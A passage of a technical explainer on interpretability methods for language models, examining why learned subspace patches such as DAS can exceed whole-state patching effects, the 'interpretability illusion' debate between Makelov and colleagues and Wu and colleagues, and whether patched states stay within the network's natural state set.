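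### Why whole-state patching is the reference

CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark, ranks seven methods on 29 linguistic tasks by how far their patches move the output. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, its published scores for DAS are typically two to three times those of whole-state patching. But whole-state patching also replaces the part that DAS patches, so it is hard to see how DAS could move the output further unless the rest of the state counteracts that part.

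Tanyel and Ayvaz use whole-state patching as the reference for every learned direction because it involves no learning, so no objective could enlarge its effect. They measure every effect in log odds, the model's score for the source's answer minus its score for the base's answer. This includes the total effect $T$ of switching the entire input.

At some sites we know the effect of whole-state patching in advance. One is the readout, the last block's output at the last position, from which the model computes its next-token scores. Patching in the source's state there makes the rest of the computation identical to the source run, so the effect is exactly $T$. Patching every position of one layer has the same effect if the two inputs line up token by token.

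Most patches target a single position in a middle layer, and later layers can still get information about the base input from the other positions. The experimenter therefore has to measure the effect of whole-state patching, $G$, separately from the total effect, $T$. $G$ can be larger than $T$, as in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, where patching the adjective and the verb of a movie review moved the answer by about 120 percent of $T$ at two layers. A learned direction inside the network is thus best compared with $G$ at the same site.

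### How a part can exceed the whole

The explanation begins by assuming a linear response. Let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ be the difference between the source and base states, and let $w$ be the gradient of the log odds with respect to the state, taken halfway between the two. To first order, adding a vector $v$ to the base state changes the log odds by $w^\top v$. Whole-state patching adds all of $\Delta$, so its effect is $w^\top \Delta$. Patching along a unit direction $d$ adds only $(d^\top\Delta)\,d$, with effect

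$$e(d) = (w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta)$$

Now take a full set of perpendicular directions $d_1, \dots, d_D$, one for each dimension of the state. The pieces $(d_j^\top\Delta)\,d_j$ add up to $\Delta$, so their effects add up to the effect of the whole:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{D} e(d_j) = w^\top \Delta$$

It follows that one part can exceed the whole only if the remaining parts, taken together, move the output back.

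Suppose a state has two activations. The input changes only the first, so $\Delta = (1, 0)$, and the output responds equally to both, so $w = (1, 1)$. Patching along (1, 0), the direction in which the state changes, gives an effect of 1. The best direction lies halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$, at about (0.924, 0.383).

| What we patch | Change to the state | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
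| Along (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Along (−0.383, 0.924) | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The second activation is the same in both runs, but patching along the best direction raises it by 0.354, and the output's response to that rise accounts for the extra effect. The perpendicular direction has a negative effect only because it undoes the rise, so no second mechanism opposes the first. Although the best direction has a larger effect than (1, 0), it matches the variable less well.

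If $w = (0, 1)$ instead, the output does not depend on what the input changes. Whole-state patching then has no effect, while patching along the best direction has an effect of 0.5. The dormant-pathway patches that Makelov and colleagues described have this form.

Real experiments average over many pairs of inputs, each with its own $w$ and $\Delta$. Tanyel and Ayvaz collect these in one symmetric matrix,

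$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[w\Delta^\top + \Delta w^\top\right]$$

so that the mean effect of patching along $d$ is $d^\top M d$. As $d$ varies, this takes every value between the smallest eigenvalue of $M$ and the largest, $\lambda_1$. The effect of whole-state patching is the trace of $M$, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues. In the example, the eigenvalues are 1.207 and −0.207, and the trace is 1. For a subspace of $k$ dimensions, the largest possible effect is the sum of the $k$ largest eigenvalues.

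If the output responds to the same direction in every pair, a single angle fixes how far a part can exceed the whole. With $\theta$ as the angle between that direction and the average change of the state,

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\text{tr}\,M} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

The formula gives 1.207 at 45 degrees, the angle in the example. On tasks with only two possible answers, the median angle at the readout was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives about 3.3. Most of the change in the state does not affect the choice between the two answers, so patching a learned direction can have a much larger effect than patching the whole state.

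The network and the inputs set this range, and the training objective determines where a direction falls within it. Cross-entropy reaches zero only when the model assigns probability 1 to the source's answer. The model rarely does so even on the source input, so training keeps rewarding a larger effect after the patched output has matched the source run.

### Changing only the objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks from six published sources, using fourteen models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. The tasks included grammatical agreement, sentiment, factual recall and indirect object identification. They trained one-dimensional DAS at the readout with several objectives, each from the same three random starting directions, and measured effects on separate test pairs. They kept the 1,168 task-model combinations that had enough test pairs and a clearly positive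 total effect.

In 1,124 of these cases, some direction's effect clearly exceeded $T$. DAS with cross-entropy found such a direction in 1,096 of them, and its median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times $T$ depending on the model. When the loss was instead the squared distance from each pair's own total effect, the median effect was within 3 percent of $T$. CDAS, a variant of DAS that trains the patched run to reproduce the source run's whole next-token distribution, had a median effect between 0.91 and 1.06 times $T$, though individual cases ranged from −0.15 to 1.95 times $T$.

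These results establish that the objective controls the size of the effect. They do not by themselves show that the excess is spurious, because minimizing a loss with its minimum at $T$ will bring the effect near $T$ wherever a direction can reach it. Patching a subspace can also legitimately have a larger effect than patching the whole state, since the state may carry two variables with opposite effects on the answer, and correctly isolating one will then yield a larger effect than patching both.

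CausalGym's agreement tasks might contain such a pair of variables, since they change the noun along with its number (for example, from "minister" to "senators"). Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt these tasks so that only the number changed. DAS still exceeded $T$ in all 84 cases, by about as much as before, while changing only the noun had no effect on average. This rules out the noun as the explanation, but another feature of plural words could still explain the result.

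The excess also appeared in subspaces of up to 64 dimensions. In indirect object identification with twenty possible names, it appeared only in subspaces of more than one dimension. Different pairs of names need different output directions in this task, and no single direction could reach $T$. With 16 or more dimensions, DAS exceeded $T$ in every case.

Cross-entropy fell short mainly on sentences where the base's answer was "ever", which the models already gave a probability of about 0.005. Lowering such a small probability further barely reduces the cross-entropy, though it would raise the log odds a great deal.

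### Learned effects inside the network

The mapping of layers below the readout covered 78 tasks in the six smallest models. Each patch covered one region of the sentence, such as the subject, and patches were applied at every second layer. The change in the input reached 18,221 of these combinations of region and layer. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them (about 90 percent), with a median excess of $0.14T$.

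Patching a region alone would understate its role if the region mattered only in combination with another. The researchers therefore also measured how much each region added when patched together with one other region of the same layer, and used whichever of the two effects was larger on the training pairs. This made little difference, as DAS still exceeded the whole-state effect at 15,998 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS moved the output even though whole-state patching showed no significant positive effect, either alone or with a second region. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 0.04 times $T$.

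Much of the excess comes from attention. An attention head computes a score for each position from the hidden state there, and the score determines how much the head reads from that position. Patching along a learned direction can raise the patched site's score where whole-state patching leaves it low, so the last position reads far more from that site. Holding all later attention weights at their values in the base run removed 58 percent of DAS's total excess over whole-state patching, while whole-state patching kept 90 percent of its own effect.

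Using $T$ as the target of the loss no longer helps much here, because most sites carry only part of the total effect. With squared error against $T$, the learned effect was a median of $0.09T$ above the whole-state effect, compared with $0.11T$ for cross-entropy. When the target was the site's own $G$ instead, the learned effect followed $G$ closely.

Patching a single direction can exceed the whole-state effect even if the direction was not trained. With indirect object identification left out and effects summed over the sites, the difference of means gave 0.88 times the whole-state effect and the average gradient gave 0.93 times, but the direction halfway between them gave 2.11 times.

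### What benchmark scores measure

CausalGym includes whole-state patching as a baseline, so we can compare its published scores for other methods with that baseline. DAS scored above whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods did so in 112 of 1,740. This fits the theory, since DAS is the only method in the ranking whose objective rewards a larger effect.

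The low scores of the simpler methods partly reflect a bug. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that CausalGym's released code swaps the token positions of the base and source sentences, which matters on 19 of the 29 tasks. They fixed the bug and reran those tasks on five small Pythia models. The difference-of-means score rose from 0.58–0.78 of the whole-state score to 0.96–0.98, and linear probes did about as well. PCA stayed low. DAS still scored roughly two to four times as much as whole-state patching, so the bug doesn't explain its lead.

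Whole-state patching had about the same effect at the regions where DAS scored highest as at its own best regions. The lead therefore doesn't show that DAS had found better sites, because DAS's effect exceeded that of whole-state patching even at the same regions.

CausalGym used its scores to trace how Pythia-1b handles sentences in which an opening "No" permits a later "any". It reports that information about the negation moves from earlier words to later ones through the layers. A rebuilt DAS map supports that account, and whole-state patching shows the same route. But the DAS map also shows strong effects at "No" in layers 6 to 8, of 1.1 to 1.4 times $T$. Whole-state patching there gives at most 0.06, and holding attention fixed removes at least 97 percent of the DAS effect. A reader with only the DAS map would conclude that the model was still relying on "No" in those layers.

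Two other benchmarks, RAVEL and MIB, mostly count how often the patched output matches the predicted answer, which may not show that a direction has a larger effect than whole-state patching. If whole-state patching already gets every pair right, a direction with three times the effect gets the same score, but if it gets some pairs wrong, a larger effect can correct them and raise the score. Among the sites inside the network where DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching, its accuracy was also significantly higher at just over half.

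RAVEL tests, among other things, whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. Whole-state patching is a poor reference for this test because it copies everything and is bound to fail. Passing the test shows that patching a subspace can isolate an attribute, which the size of an effect cannot show.

### Where the first-order argument stops holding

The separate effects of the parts sum exactly to their joint effect only if the network responds linearly. Otherwise, the sum differs from the joint effect by the interaction term from the previous section.

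The approximation is very good at the readout, where the trace of $M$ was typically within 4 percent of $T$ in every model except Gemma-2-9B. This accuracy comes partly from the test design. Many test sets contain every pair in both directions, with base and source exchanged, and at the readout the second-order errors of a pair and its reverse cancel in the average.

Gemma-2-9B is the exception because it passes its final scores through a curve that levels off at 30. The best direction exceeded the predicted maximum in 47 of the model's 71 tasks, but in none after the researchers removed the curve.

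The theory explains less inside the network. Cross-entropy DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 of the 18,221 sites, and holding attention fixed removed 85 percent of its effect at those sites. Attention can saturate, so the initial slope is a poor guide to the outcome. The theory also ranked sites by their excess only moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.62. On the RAVEL tasks the correlation was 0.32, and knowing only the layer worked better.

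The argument applies only to orthogonal linear components of a state, so the features of a sparse dictionary or a nonlinear map need not add up in this way. The comparison with whole-state patching remains valid despite all these failures because both effects are measured.

### What to report with a learned direction

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check with three steps:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, alone and together with one other region, and give the larger figure with a confidence interval. At the readout it equals $T$ and needs no measurement.
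2. Divide the learned effect by it. If the ratio is clearly above one, attribute the excess to the training objective, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If the whole-state effect is not clearly above zero, do not take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention held fixed. The check needs at most five patched runs per test pair and no gradients. The table shows its results for Qwen2.5-0.5B on the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", with effects in multiples of $T$.

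| Site | DAS effect | Whole-state effect | Ratio | Share of DAS effect removed by fixing attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | About 0 | – | 88% |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |

A ratio near one does not prove that the direction is correct. The gradient at the readout gives a ratio of one for almost any task with two answers, simply because the output responds to it. The whole-state figure can also be too low, because it misses effects that the network produces only through three or more regions at once.

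A random subspace of the same rank is another common control. The rank has to match because larger subspaces transfer more of the state. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) used this control in a study of negation. The models judged whether a claim such as "John visited PlaceA" was true, false or unknown, given assumptions such as "John did not visit PlaceA". The hypothesis was that a model first checks whether the two sentences describe the same event, then whether exactly one of them negates it.

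They trained a 64-dimensional subspace for each variable in Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. They overwrote each subspace's coordinates with those from randomly chosen examples, and did the same to a random 64-dimensional subspace. For the variable for whether the two sentences agree in polarity, overwriting the learned subspace lowered accuracy by 50 to 64 percentage points more than overwriting the random one.

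This is good evidence that the model's answers depend on something in the subspace, but a random subspace is a weak baseline. On average, 64 random dimensions out of 4,096 capture one sixty-fourth of the squared length of any change in the state. On CausalGym, random directions scored at most 2 percent of what whole-state patching did. Beating this baseline therefore doesn't distinguish a sound direction from an inflated one.

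Testing on held-out pairs guards against a direction that fits only its training examples. If the direction could overfit to something that several pairs share, such as an event, those pairs must all go in the same split. Doan and colleagues divided 1,000 events into 700 for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing, and kept all prompts about an event in the same group. They also kept the held-out events from appearing as distractors in training.

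An excess usually remains under this test, because a direction that pushes every input too far will also push new inputs too far. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that on held-out prompts from RAVEL, DAS still exceeded $T$ in 223 of the 224 cases where it could. When the test sentences had a different construction from the training sentences, the excess often disappeared, but much of the effect disappeared too. On one such test, the median DAS effect fell to 0.45 times $T$.

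A more informative test is to freeze the subspace and try it under conditions that should not matter if the hypothesis is true. Doan and colleagues trained their polarity subspace only on "did not". Copying its coordinates from a "did not" sentence into one with another form of negation worked at least 98 percent of the time, including for "failed to", which contains no negation word. The patching broke down when the source sentences described two different events. Patches that should have reversed the answer still did so over 99 percent of the time, but patches that should have left it unchanged succeeded in at most 13.5 percent of cases.

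## Patches that work through a pathway the network does not use

Patching a single direction can change a network's output even when copying the entire state has no effect. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the patch seems to locate a variable in a part of the network that plays no role in the task. Two activations and a linear output are enough to produce the effect, so it doesn't depend on nonlinearity.

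### An example with two activations

Suppose a hidden state has two activations, *x* and *y*, and the output is *y*. On natural inputs, *x* changes with the variable we care about, while *y* is always 0. The base state is (0, 0) and the source state is (2, 0).

We patch along (1, 1)/√2. The source's coordinate along that direction is 2/√2 = √2, and the base's is 0. The patch therefore adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1) to the base.

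| What we copy from the source | Resulting state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | 0 |
| The whole state | (2, 0) | 0 |
| The coordinate along (1, 1)/√2 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| The coordinate along (1, −1)/√2 | (1, −1) | −1 |

Makelov and colleagues call the *x* direction causally disconnected because it differs between the two inputs but does not affect the output. The *y* direction is dormant because it could change the output but stays at 0 on natural inputs. The patched direction mixes the two. The source and base differ along this direction because of its *x* part, and the patch changes the output through its *y* part. Patching either *x* or *y* alone has no effect, since the output does not depend on *x* and patching *y* only replaces a 0 with a 0.

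Linear response holds exactly in this example. The effects of the two perpendicular patches are 1 and −1, which sum to 0, the effect of copying the whole state. Linear encoding holds too, because the coordinate along (1, 1)/√2 determines *x* for every natural state.

This example violates the assumption that coordinates can be recombined freely. In every natural state, the coordinates along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 are equal. The patch sets one of them to √2 and leaves the other at 0, a combination that no natural input produces. So a patch can give a misleading result even in a fully linear system.

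The size of the edit wouldn't reveal the problem either. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that a subspace patch never moves the state further than a whole-state patch would. Here the subspace patch moves the state by 1.41, while a whole-state patch would move it by 2.

The size of the effect also depends on the angle α between the patched direction and the *x* axis. The patch raises *y* by 2 cos α sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees. Makelov and colleagues prove that this holds for any such pair of directions, so training a direction for the largest effect should produce a roughly equal mixture of the two.

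### When the whole-state comparison does not help

Copying the whole state exposed the problem above, but it can miss the same problem in a slightly larger network. Makelov and colleagues describe a network that turns an input *x* into three hidden activations, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the output always equals the input. The first activation is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third appears to carry the input to the output.

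With 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, copying the third activation gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Copying the whole state also gives 5. Tanyel and Ayvaz use this example to show that their check from the previous section measures the size of an effect but not whether the direction is right.

### Unused directions in a feed-forward block

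Real networks have many disconnected directions. A feed-forward block in GPT-2 small expands the 768 numbers of the residual stream into 3,072 hidden activations, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ to return to 768. $W_{\text{out}}$ must therefore map a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions, its null space, to zero. Activity in the null space can vary with the input, but the block's output depends only on activity in the row space, which has at most 768 dimensions.

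We can split any direction $v$ in the hidden activations into a null-space part and a row-space part. With $\Delta$ for the source activations minus the base activations, patching along $v$ changes the block's output by

$$\left(\Delta^\top v_{\text{null}} + \Delta^\top v_{\text{row}}\right) W_{\text{out}}\, v_{\text{row}}$$

The first term corresponds to the pathway in the two-activation example. A difference that the output matrix maps to zero determines how far the patch moves the activation along a direction that affects the matrix's output.

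Makelov and colleagues test whether a patch relies on this route by removing the null-space part of its direction, rescaling the row-space part to length one, and patching along that instead. If the row-space part alone carries the variable, most of the effect should remain. They also copy all of the block's activations at once.

### Two directions in the indirect object task

Their main experiment used the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, where the right answer is "Mary" and the repeated name is "John". The model relies partly on a position signal, which records whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. A few heads in layers 7 and 8 write this signal at the last token, and name-copying heads in later layers use it to select which name to attend to. The feed-forward block of layer 8 is between the two groups, but earlier work on the circuit had found that it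 contributes little.

Each base prompt differed from its source prompt only in the order of the first two names. "Mary" is the right answer for both, so switching the entire input should hardly change the answer. But copying the position signal alone should make the name-copying heads attend to the wrong position and the model answer "John".

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction in the block's hidden activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. They tested both directions on sentences with an unseen template and new names, objects and places. The main score is the percentage of the logit difference that the patch removes. At 100 percent the two names have equal logits on average, and above that the wrong name has the higher logit.

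| What the patch copies | Logit difference removed | Share of patches that produce the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| **Feed-forward block, layer 8** | | |
| All hidden activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| **Residual stream after layer 8** | | |
| Whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
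| Its part that the name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The rest of it | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Copying the whole block slightly strengthens the right answer, but copying one direction within it removes almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappears when the direction's null-space part is removed. The row-space and null-space parts have lengths of about 0.75 and 0.65, close to the predicted equal split. If the response is linear, these figures imply that variation along the row-space part accounts for only about 8 points of the 46.7-point reduction, and variation along the null-space part accounts for the other 39.

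Similarly, the block's output depends only weakly on the order of the names before the patch, but strongly and with the opposite sign after it.

In a further experiment, Makelov and colleagues ran a block with random weights alongside the real one, which they left in place because replacing it might have made the model produce nonsense. They trained a direction in the random block's activations, patched along it, and added the resulting change to the real block's output. This lowered the logit difference even more than patching the real block had. I find this hard to reconcile with the idea that training had stored a position variable in the block, since the random weights were never trained.

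Larger subspaces don't avoid the problem. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace of the block removed 62 percent of the logit difference. Makelov and colleagues then split each of the subspace's directions into null-space and row-space parts and patched the 200 resulting dimensions together. This copies each part's own value, so variation in the null space can no longer change the row-space component. The effect fell to 17 percent. The same procedure in the residual stream left the effect about as large as before.

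The direction in the residual stream passed several other tests. Every part of the residual stream is visible to at least one later component, so Makelov and colleagues measured how much of the direction lies in the 192 dimensions that three name-copying heads read to determine where they attend. About 91 percent of its length does, compared with about half for a random direction. They also computed the direction that most shifts those heads' attention between the two names. Its cosine similarity with the trained direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random pairs. Only the heads already known to write the position signal wrote to the trained direction differently for the two name orders.

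### Factual recall and rank-one editing

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. For 40 pairs of facts across eight relations, they trained directions to replace the answer for one subject with the answer for the other. Patching along a trained direction in a feed-forward block often made the model give the other subject's answer. The effect disappeared when they patched along only the row-space part of the direction, and also when they copied all of the block's activations.

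ROME, a model-editing method for changing a fact that a model recalls, adds a rank-one matrix $ab^\top$ to a block's output matrix. For hidden activations $u$, this changes the block's output by $(b^\top u)\,a$. A one-dimensional patch also adds a vector to the block's output. If we set $a$ to that vector and choose $b$ so that $b^\top u = 1$ for the base activations, the edit and the patch have exactly the same effect at that token.

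In the two-activation example, let the base be (1, 0), the source (3, 0), and the output weights (0, 1). Patching along (1, 1)/√2 changes the base to (2, 1), which gives an output of 1. Getting the same output from the unpatched base requires changing the weights to (1, 1), which connects the output to the first activation, which the original weights ignore.

Unlike a patch, an edit affects every token, but edits built from the trained patches succeeded about as often as the patches did.

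Makelov and colleagues also started from ROME edits and approximated each with an intervention on one direction. This intervention is less constrained than a patch, because the vector can have any length and zero replaces the source's coordinate. It closely matched ROME in layers 20 to 35. They scored the intervention by how far it raised the new answer's probability towards 1, and every score was below 0.001 when they removed the vector's null-space part.

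This could explain an earlier finding that ROME can change a fact even in layers that don't seem to store it. An edit can reasonably use a dormant pathway, since its purpose is to change the model, but its success doesn't show that the layer had stored the fact. The comparison covers the new answer's probability and the overall size of the change to the model, but not whether related facts change accordingly.

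### Why such directions should be common

Suppose one component writes a binary feature to the residual stream and a much later component reads it. Makelov and colleagues argue that every feed-forward block between them probably contains a misleading direction, even if the block has nothing to do with the task.

Such a direction requires two others. The first is a direction in the hidden activations that makes the block write the feature. This direction exists because $W_{\text{out}}$ has full rank, so every output can be produced by some combination of hidden activations. The second is a null-space direction along which the activations vary with the feature. The block receives the feature from the residual stream, so its hidden activations will usually vary with the feature along such a direction, unless the nonlinear function removes that information.

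That last condition mostly holds in GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues compared the geometry of the activations before the nonlinear function with their geometry afterwards in the null space. In every layer but the first, a linear fit between the two explained at least about 80 percent of the variance. In a separate test, they added or subtracted a random direction in the residual stream and trained a classifier to tell from the block's activations which they had done. The classifier's accuracy was 83 percent when the change was one-thousandth the length of the residual stream vector, and 99.6 percent when it was a tenth.

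This is a good argument that misleading directions exist in many blocks. It gives less evidence of how large their effects are, and the experiments that measured those effects covered only two tasks.

### Is the definition sound?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several developers of DAS, agree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the phenomenon is likely to be common in feed-forward blocks. But they regard it as a fact about the geometry of representations rather than an illusion.

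They argue in part that natural states vary in null-space directions, so a faithful representation may well have a null-space part. They are right, so finding such a part is no reason to reject a direction. A difference of means, for example, will usually have one. In the two-activation example, the difference of means points along *x*, which lies entirely in the null space, and patching along it has no effect, as it should. Problems arise when a direction combines null-space variation with a dormant part.

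They also argue that the row-space test would reject the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. In the three-activation network, that direction is the third activation, (0, 0, 1). Its row-space part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that vector without rescaling raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. In a footnote, Wu and colleagues say that rescaling the vector to length one, as the original code does, would make the shortfall larger.

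The footnote is mistaken. The rescaled vector is (0, 2, 1)/√5. The source and base differ by 4/√5 along this vector, and moving one unit along it raises the output by √5. The patch therefore raises the output by 4, from 1 to 5, with no shortfall.

Rescaling doesn't fix the test, because this network's row space has only one dimension. The misleading direction therefore has the same rescaled row-space part as the supposedly genuine one, and both pass. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40 percent of its effect and the supposedly genuine one keeps 20 percent, the opposite of what the test should show. Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't separate the two directions here, although their footnote gets the arithmetic wrong.

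An appendix by Makelov and colleagues points to a stronger version of the objection. We can write the third activation as

$$(0,0,1) = \tfrac{1}{3}(1,-1,2) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,1,1)$$

The output ignores the first vector on the right. The second can change the output, but natural states, which all have the form (*x*, 0, *x*), never vary along it. The "genuine" direction is therefore itself the sum of a disconnected direction and a dormant one perpendicular to it. Rotating the axes makes the genuine and misleading directions swap roles, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this example.

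Wu and colleagues interpret the rotation differently. The network computes *x* − *x* + *x* on suitable axes. Replacing either positive copy with the source's value gives the right answer, so both are legitimate places to find the variable. They describe this as several causal abstractions fitting the same network.

Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that real networks have meaningful boundaries. Swapping the roles of the two directions in GPT-2 would require mixing the activations of attention heads with those of a feed-forward block, and there is much evidence that heads and blocks have different functions. I think this defence is reasonable, but it makes the verdict depend on how we divide the network into parts as well as on the algebra.

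Even if we keep the boundary, the block might contain two subspaces that both carry the position signal and normally cancel each other, as the perpendicular patches in the two-activation example did with effects of 1 and −1. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they consider it unlikely because exact cancellation of strong signals would be strange, and stranger still if it happened in every block between two communicating heads. The random-weights experiment suggests the cancellation is more likely a by-product of algebra than something the model learned.

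Swapping the order of the names in that block alone does not push GPT-2 towards the wrong name, whether or not signals are cancelling there. For a claim about how the model produces its ordinary answers, this −8 percent result matters more than what we call the phenomenon.

### Are the observed cases artefacts?

Wu and colleagues also question whether the experiments found anything worth explaining. The trained direction in the block produced the wrong name only 4.2 percent of the time, in a model that gets the task right about 92 percent of the time. They conclude that DAS failed to find any relevant structure and that a researcher using IIA would have rejected the direction. In their own replication, IIA was 70 percent in the residual stream and 4 percent in the block.

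They add that the logit-difference score can exaggerate a patch's effect. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half of the logit difference without changing the model's answer.

That example is correct but unrepresentative. The average logit difference on the test sentences was about 3.3, or odds of about 27 to 1 in favour of the right name. Removing 46.7 percent of that difference would reduce the odds to about 6 to 1. The model would still answer "Mary", but the change is substantial.

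IIA has the opposite weakness, since it can be near zero for a component that matters. When Wu and colleagues trained a direction in each head of layer 8 separately, every head scored an IIA of about 0. But when they trained one direction on the heads together, leaving out one head at a time, the IIA fell most without head 6. Several heads share the position signal, so none can change the answer alone. Makelov and colleagues make the same point about their metric, arguing that three components like the block would be enough to change the answer.

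A high IIA threshold would still have filtered out this direction, but it offers less protection where a single component can change the answer, as in the experiment on facts.

Wu and colleagues' complaint is stronger here. The experiment trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so training could succeed by finding any direction that makes the network output the source's answer, which is a trivial hypothesis about the network. They would train on many examples and test on new ones. This is a good reason not to treat those directions as evidence for a general variable such as "city", but it doesn't explain why copying the whole block fails on the same pairs where patching one direction succeeds.

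Overfitting can't explain the indirect object result either, since that direction also worked on unseen names and an unseen template. Makelov and colleagues found substantial overfitting when they trained on sentences with only two names, but even then, DAS had little success in layers where training on the full data had also failed. A direction that works on new inputs may still use a dormant pathway, since the pathway may work just as well on those inputs.

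Wu and colleagues also object to drawing causal conclusions from plots of activations. The plots show that the null-space part separates the two name orders better than the row-space part does. On their own, they would prove little about what the network uses, but the comparison of patches in the table supports the same conclusion without relying on the plots.

### Where to patch, and what else to check

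Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS at bottlenecks, above all in the residual stream, and checking how a subspace affects the output as well as whether it does. Every earlier component adds its output to the residual stream, so a signal that has already reached the last token can't bypass a patch to the residual stream there. Most signals can bypass a feed-forward block, because the residual stream carries them past it. Even with a residual stream patch at the last token, though, later layers can still read signals from other positions.

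Their own checks suggest what further evidence to collect:

- Copy the whole component, and see whether the effect has the same sign and a similar size.
- Remove any part of the direction that later layers cannot read, and patch again.
- Find the components that write to the direction on natural inputs.
- Compare the direction with the one that the next component in the circuit reads.

The last two checks are the most informative because they concern the unpatched network, but also the most demanding because they require some prior knowledge of the circuit.

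Subspaces can also be chosen without using their effects. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) rotates the hidden states and divides the coordinates into groups that share as little information as possible. In the two-activation example, the coordinates along (1, 1) and (1, −1) are always equal, so each determines the other. The method should therefore choose the original axes instead, where patching either activation has no effect. Huang and Hahn argue that independent subspaces can be recombined more or less freely, and they also follow the advice to patch the residual stream.

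Unlike the row-space test, this directly addresses free recombination. But it reduces dependence only on average over the text used to fit the subspaces. Two subspaces could be nearly independent on that text and still be closely linked in the narrow set of prompts used for a patching experiment.

Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that the direction Makelov and colleagues accept removes 140.7 percent of the logit difference, more than the 123.6 percent removed by copying the whole residual state. The figure is still 127.5 percent after Makelov and colleagues discard the part that the name-copying heads don't read. By the standard of the previous section, the excess doesn't count as extra evidence for the direction.

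Training probably explains some of it, because the objective rewarded a larger logit difference without limit. The direction computed from the heads' attention, without that objective, removes 111.5 percent, or about nine-tenths of the whole-state effect. This supports the claim that the position signal lies close to these directions. Makelov and colleagues suggest that the trained direction has a larger effect than the computed one because it also reaches other heads, including backups for the name-copying heads. If those backups contribute little on natural inputs, part of the trained direction's effect may also come through a dormant pathway.

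## Checking whether the patched state is one the network can reach

In the two-activation example above, each coordinate of the patched state came from a real run, but no input produces the two together. Every subspace patch carries this risk, because it combines the source run's coordinates inside the subspace with the base run's coordinates outside it. A researcher can check for this by comparing patched states with states that real inputs produce, without knowing which pathway a patch might use.

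How often a patched state falls outside the set of natural states depends on the shape of that set. Suppose the set is a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin, so that the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and proves that coordinate swaps always stay inside a set only if the set contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take. A convex set (one without dents or holes) meets this condition only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

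For DAS, the relevant axes are the rotated ones, and a single fixed patch requires only that any subspace value can occur with any remainder. The "and" network met that condition, since its four states are the corners of a square on the rotated axes. The condition probably fails often in language. If the subspace holds grammatical number and the remainder holds the noun, patching "singular" into the state for "scissors" gives a combination that almost no text produces. When the condition fails, the theorem guarantees that patching between some pair of states gives a state the network can't reach, but it doesn't establish how many pairs do this or whether later layers respond differently to the result.

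### How far common edits move the state

Grant and colleagues measured the divergence for three kinds of edit. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they added the difference between two average states and, separately, replaced states with their reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a state as a combination of a few learned features. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, they used Boundless DAS. For each edited state, they found the natural state it should have matched.

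Their main measure was the earth mover's distance (EMD), the smallest average distance by which we would have to move the points of one cloud to turn it into the other:

$$\text{EMD} = \min_{\gamma} \sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - \hat{h}_j \rVert$$

Here $h_i$ are natural states, $\hat{h}_j$ are edited ones, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the share of the cloud that moves between $h_i$ and $\hat{h}_j$. For all three kinds of edit, the distance was larger than in a baseline comparing natural states with other natural states. Grant and colleagues don't conclude that the methods are invalid, because a state can be unnatural in ways that don't matter.

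### Harmless and pernicious divergence

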